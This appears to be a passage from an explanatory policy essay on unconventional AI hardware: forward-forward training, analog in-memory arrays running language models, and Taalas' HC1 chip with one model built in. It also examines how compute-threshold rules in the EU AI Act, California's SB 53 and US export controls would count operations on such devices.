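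In one of Hinton's tests, on handwritten digits, a forward-forward network reached an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the training images. Backpropagation needed about 20 passes for a similar result. Backpropagation takes 6 operations per weight for each example, while forward-forward takes about 8 per weight for each pair of real and false examples (4 for the two forward passes and 4 for the weight changes). Forward-forward therefore used roughly four times as many operations in total. If a large model were ever trained this way, a threshold based on experience with backpropagation would be too strict.

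### Passing on what a device has learned

Hinton proposes transferring knowledge between devices by distillation, with the old device as the teacher and the new one as the student. The student can learn whatever settings suit its own circuits, but the developer has to repeat the process for every device, whereas the developer of a digital model can copy a file. If teaching one device takes 1% as much work as the original training, teaching 10,000 devices takes 100 times as much work as that training.

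Critics have concentrated on this drawback. In a forum discussion that the gears to ascension (2023) opened with *Hinton*, a reader called nicky saw little use for such devices unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper than ordinary chips. The gears to ascension replied that most of the benefit comes from computing inside the memory, which does not require an uncopyable device. That seems right, since Mead's figures show that digital chips that keep data close to the circuits have already cut power use by factors of 10 to 1,000.

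The same reply applies to the energy argument in *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023). The paper recommends mortal hardware partly because moving data between a processor and separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. It also makes a larger claim, which the energy figures neither support nor undermine. It extends Hinton's idea from learning to survival, arguing that a mortal system has to maintain itself in a changing environment, as an organism does, and that artificial general intelligence may depend on this.

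It is also unclear how hard such a device would be to copy. Kleiner reads Hinton's proposal in two ways. In the first, the device performs an ordinary computation whose details no outsider knows, so someone with good enough instruments could copy it. In the second, it uses physical properties that lie outside ordinary digital computation. The gears to ascension expects that people could scan a device, make an imperfect copy and then improve the copy by distillation.

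With mortal hardware, nobody could steal a model by copying a file of weights or publish it for anyone to download. But each device would have learned slightly different things, so a safety test on one would give regulators weaker evidence about the others.

### Multiplying with voltages and currents

Analog in-memory computing is the closest existing technology. It uses a grid of memory cells, with one wire for each row and one for each column.

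1. Engineers set the conductance of each cell, which is how easily current flows through it, to represent a weight.
2. Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages and apply one to each row.
3. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, by Ohm's law.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire and add up.
5. Another converter measures the total and turns it back into a digital number.

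Suppose two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the cells they drive in one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. The currents through the cells are 2 and 3 microamps, and the column wire carries their sum, 5 microamps. A pair of cells can represent a negative weight if the circuit subtracts one current from the other. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions in one step, without moving the weights out of memory.

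The result is approximate because engineers cannot set a conductance exactly, it may drift afterwards, and the circuits add noise. The output converter also rounds the result, to one of 64 levels if it has 6 bits. The two most common kinds of cell are phase-change memory (PCM), which stores a value as the fraction of a tiny piece of material that is crystalline, and resistive memory (ReRAM), which stores it in a conducting path through an insulator.

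These arrays are not mortal in Hinton's sense if the developer trains the model on ordinary chips and keeps the weights file. The developer can then load the same weights onto another array or back onto a GPU.

### Language models on analog arrays

Language models must be adapted to tolerate the errors. In 2025 Büchel and colleagues retrained two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, with added analog noise. The resulting "analog foundation models" performed about as well under that noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

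Retraining is expensive, and *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (November 2026) presents a method that avoids it. Models were tested one day after their weights were programmed into phase-change memory (PCM) or resistive memory (ReRAM). Averaged over four multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of unmodified models fell nearly to chance in most settings. The method raised accuracy by an average of 28.1 percentage points.

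| Model | Parameters | Accuracy lost with 6- and 8-bit converters |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | Less than 4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Less than 4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | More than the larger models |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | More than the larger models |

Using 4-bit converters lowered scores by only another 3 points on average. A loss of up to 4 points is still larger than the roughly one-point difference Roig found between makes of digital chip. Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test, and a reasoning model might lose more because it has to write thousands of tokens, each depending on the last.

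In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) went further and did some of the training with analog arrays. They kept the weights of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B fixed and trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter might have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as the matrix. The developers can use backpropagation here because they know the design and programmed the main weights themselves, but errors enter in the forward pass, the backward pass and the physical updates.

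Updates are difficult because training makes many tiny changes, while a cell has a limited number of levels. If a cell has 64 levels between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.03, so an update of 0.0001 is far too small to store. Li and colleagues save up small updates until the total is large enough to program. They also reshape the inputs to reduce multiplication errors, which improved fine-tuning on both models.

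An adapter trained this way could be partly mortal. It learns both to do the task and to compensate for the hardware's errors, so it might work less well on another array, although the main weights would still transfer.

### A chip with one model built in

In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas announced the HC1, a fully digital chip that contains the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the weights sit in mask ROM, memory that cannot be rewritten after manufacture. According to the company, a single transistor both stores a weight and does the multiplication. The chip also has some rewritable memory for the text in progress and for adapters. To build in a new model, Taalas changes two metal layers in the design, and it says it can go from a set of weights to working cards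 in two months.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic reports that the company's chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative. These figures come from the company's own tests. Bajic admits that the chip loses some quality because it stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits. The second generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

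heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that the HC1 can run only its built-in model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that a compressed version of the model can run on other hardware, even, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer. The HC1's owner can change the length of text it handles and add adapters, but has to buy a new chip to replace the model.

The HC1 also poses a problem for Kleiner's argument about consciousness. Kleiner reasons that if consciousness is a computation, and some animal that nobody could program is conscious, then consciousness must be a mortal computation and no program can constitute it. This assumes that anything able to carry out a program can also carry out the elementary instructions behind it. But a hard-wired chip such as the HC1 can do the same job as a GPU program without being able to run a GPU's instructions. Kleiner could reply that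 the chip performs a different computation with the same outputs.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, which makes hard-wired chips, and combine the technology with its own GPUs. The purchase closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

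### Is a summed current an operation?

The EU AI Act counts operations on floating-point numbers, and California's SB 53 counts integer or floating-point operations. An analog array computes with continuous quantities, such as a current of 5 microamps, which have no digits or fixed precision and so are neither integers nor floating-point numbers. Read literally, both laws leave out the array's multiplications and count only the digital work around it.

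A regulator could answer that the array and its converters together take in whole numbers and give out whole numbers, which makes the whole process an integer operation. The regulator would then have to decide how many operations one step contains. For an array of 256 by 256 cells, the choice matters enormously:

| Reading | Operations in one step | Count for a training run equivalent to 10^26 digital operations |
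|---|---|---|
| Analog work does not count | 0 | 0 |
| Each column's result is one operation | 256 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Each cell does a multiplication and an addition | 131,072 | 10^26 |

The first two readings would put the run far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The problem is smaller in the EU than the Act's wording suggests, because the Commission lets providers estimate compute from the model's design instead of from the hardware. But the formula for that estimate uses a factor of 6, which is wrong for forward-forward training. It also requires the number of parameters, which nobody could supply for a device with unknown connections.

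### The rated speed of a chip that runs one model

The HC1 is digital, which makes its operations easier to define, but not its speed. Generating 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion weights takes about 272 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of an H100's 16-bit rating. But for a single user, the HC1 is about 80 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit weights, because the H100 must read the weights from memory for each token and can do so only about 209 times per second.

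The figure of 272 trillion may also be far too low as a maximum. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a token passes through them in order. If each layer has its own circuits, 31 of the 32 are idle at any moment when the chip serves one user, and tokens from other users could fill them. Taalas has not disclosed enough about the design to settle this, or the bit length of the numbers that the weights multiply. Taalas' *Products* page gives the chip's area as 815 square millimetres, which is enough to work out where it might fall under the 2023 US export rule for data-centre chips:

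| Assumed speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | Total processing performance | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 | 6 | 1,632 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 272 | 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | Lower |
| 8,704 (all 32 layers busy) | 6 | 52,224 | 64.1 | Upper |

None of these ratings measures what the rule is meant to control. The HC1 cannot train a new model, so a cluster of 10,000 would not help its owner pretrain one. The cluster could answer an enormous number of questions, but only as well as a small model from 2024.

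### What a regulator could count instead

The simplest way to apply a compute threshold to analog arrays is to count equivalent digital operations, the multiplications and additions a digital chip would need for the same step. Developers can calculate the count from the size of the arrays and how often they use them. It would overstate what some analog models can do, since noisy arithmetic may require more training for the same result, but that is acceptable in a first filter. Electricity would be easier to meter, but a limit on it would allow the most computation on the most efficient hardware.

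Equivalent operations would not work as a measure for a mortal device whose inner structure nobody knows. A regulator would have to test what the device can do after it has learned, and would probably have to test each device or at least a sample.

A capability test also suits a chip with built-in weights, because the regulator knows which model it will run. The test would have to cover adapters, since an owner could use one to change the model's behaviour. An export official could then ask what the built-in model adds to what the buyer already has. An HC1 gives its buyer a faster way to run a model that anyone can download. A similar chip containing a closed frontier model would give the buyer that model's weights, and the official could not tell this from the chip's rated speed.

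### Distance from frontier training

Neither kind of hardware is close to training a frontier model. Phi-4, the largest model in the analog tests, had been trained on digital chips and has less than a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Li and colleagues trained only small adapters. Hinton tried the forward-forward algorithm on small image networks. A legislator who added "or equivalent analog operations" to a definition today would be preparing for future hardware.

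Hard-wired chips may soon run frontier models, though they cannot train them. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and Taalas expects its next generation to hold about 20 billion per chip, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 80 of those. Bajic announced in February that the target for deploying a frontier model on them was this winter.
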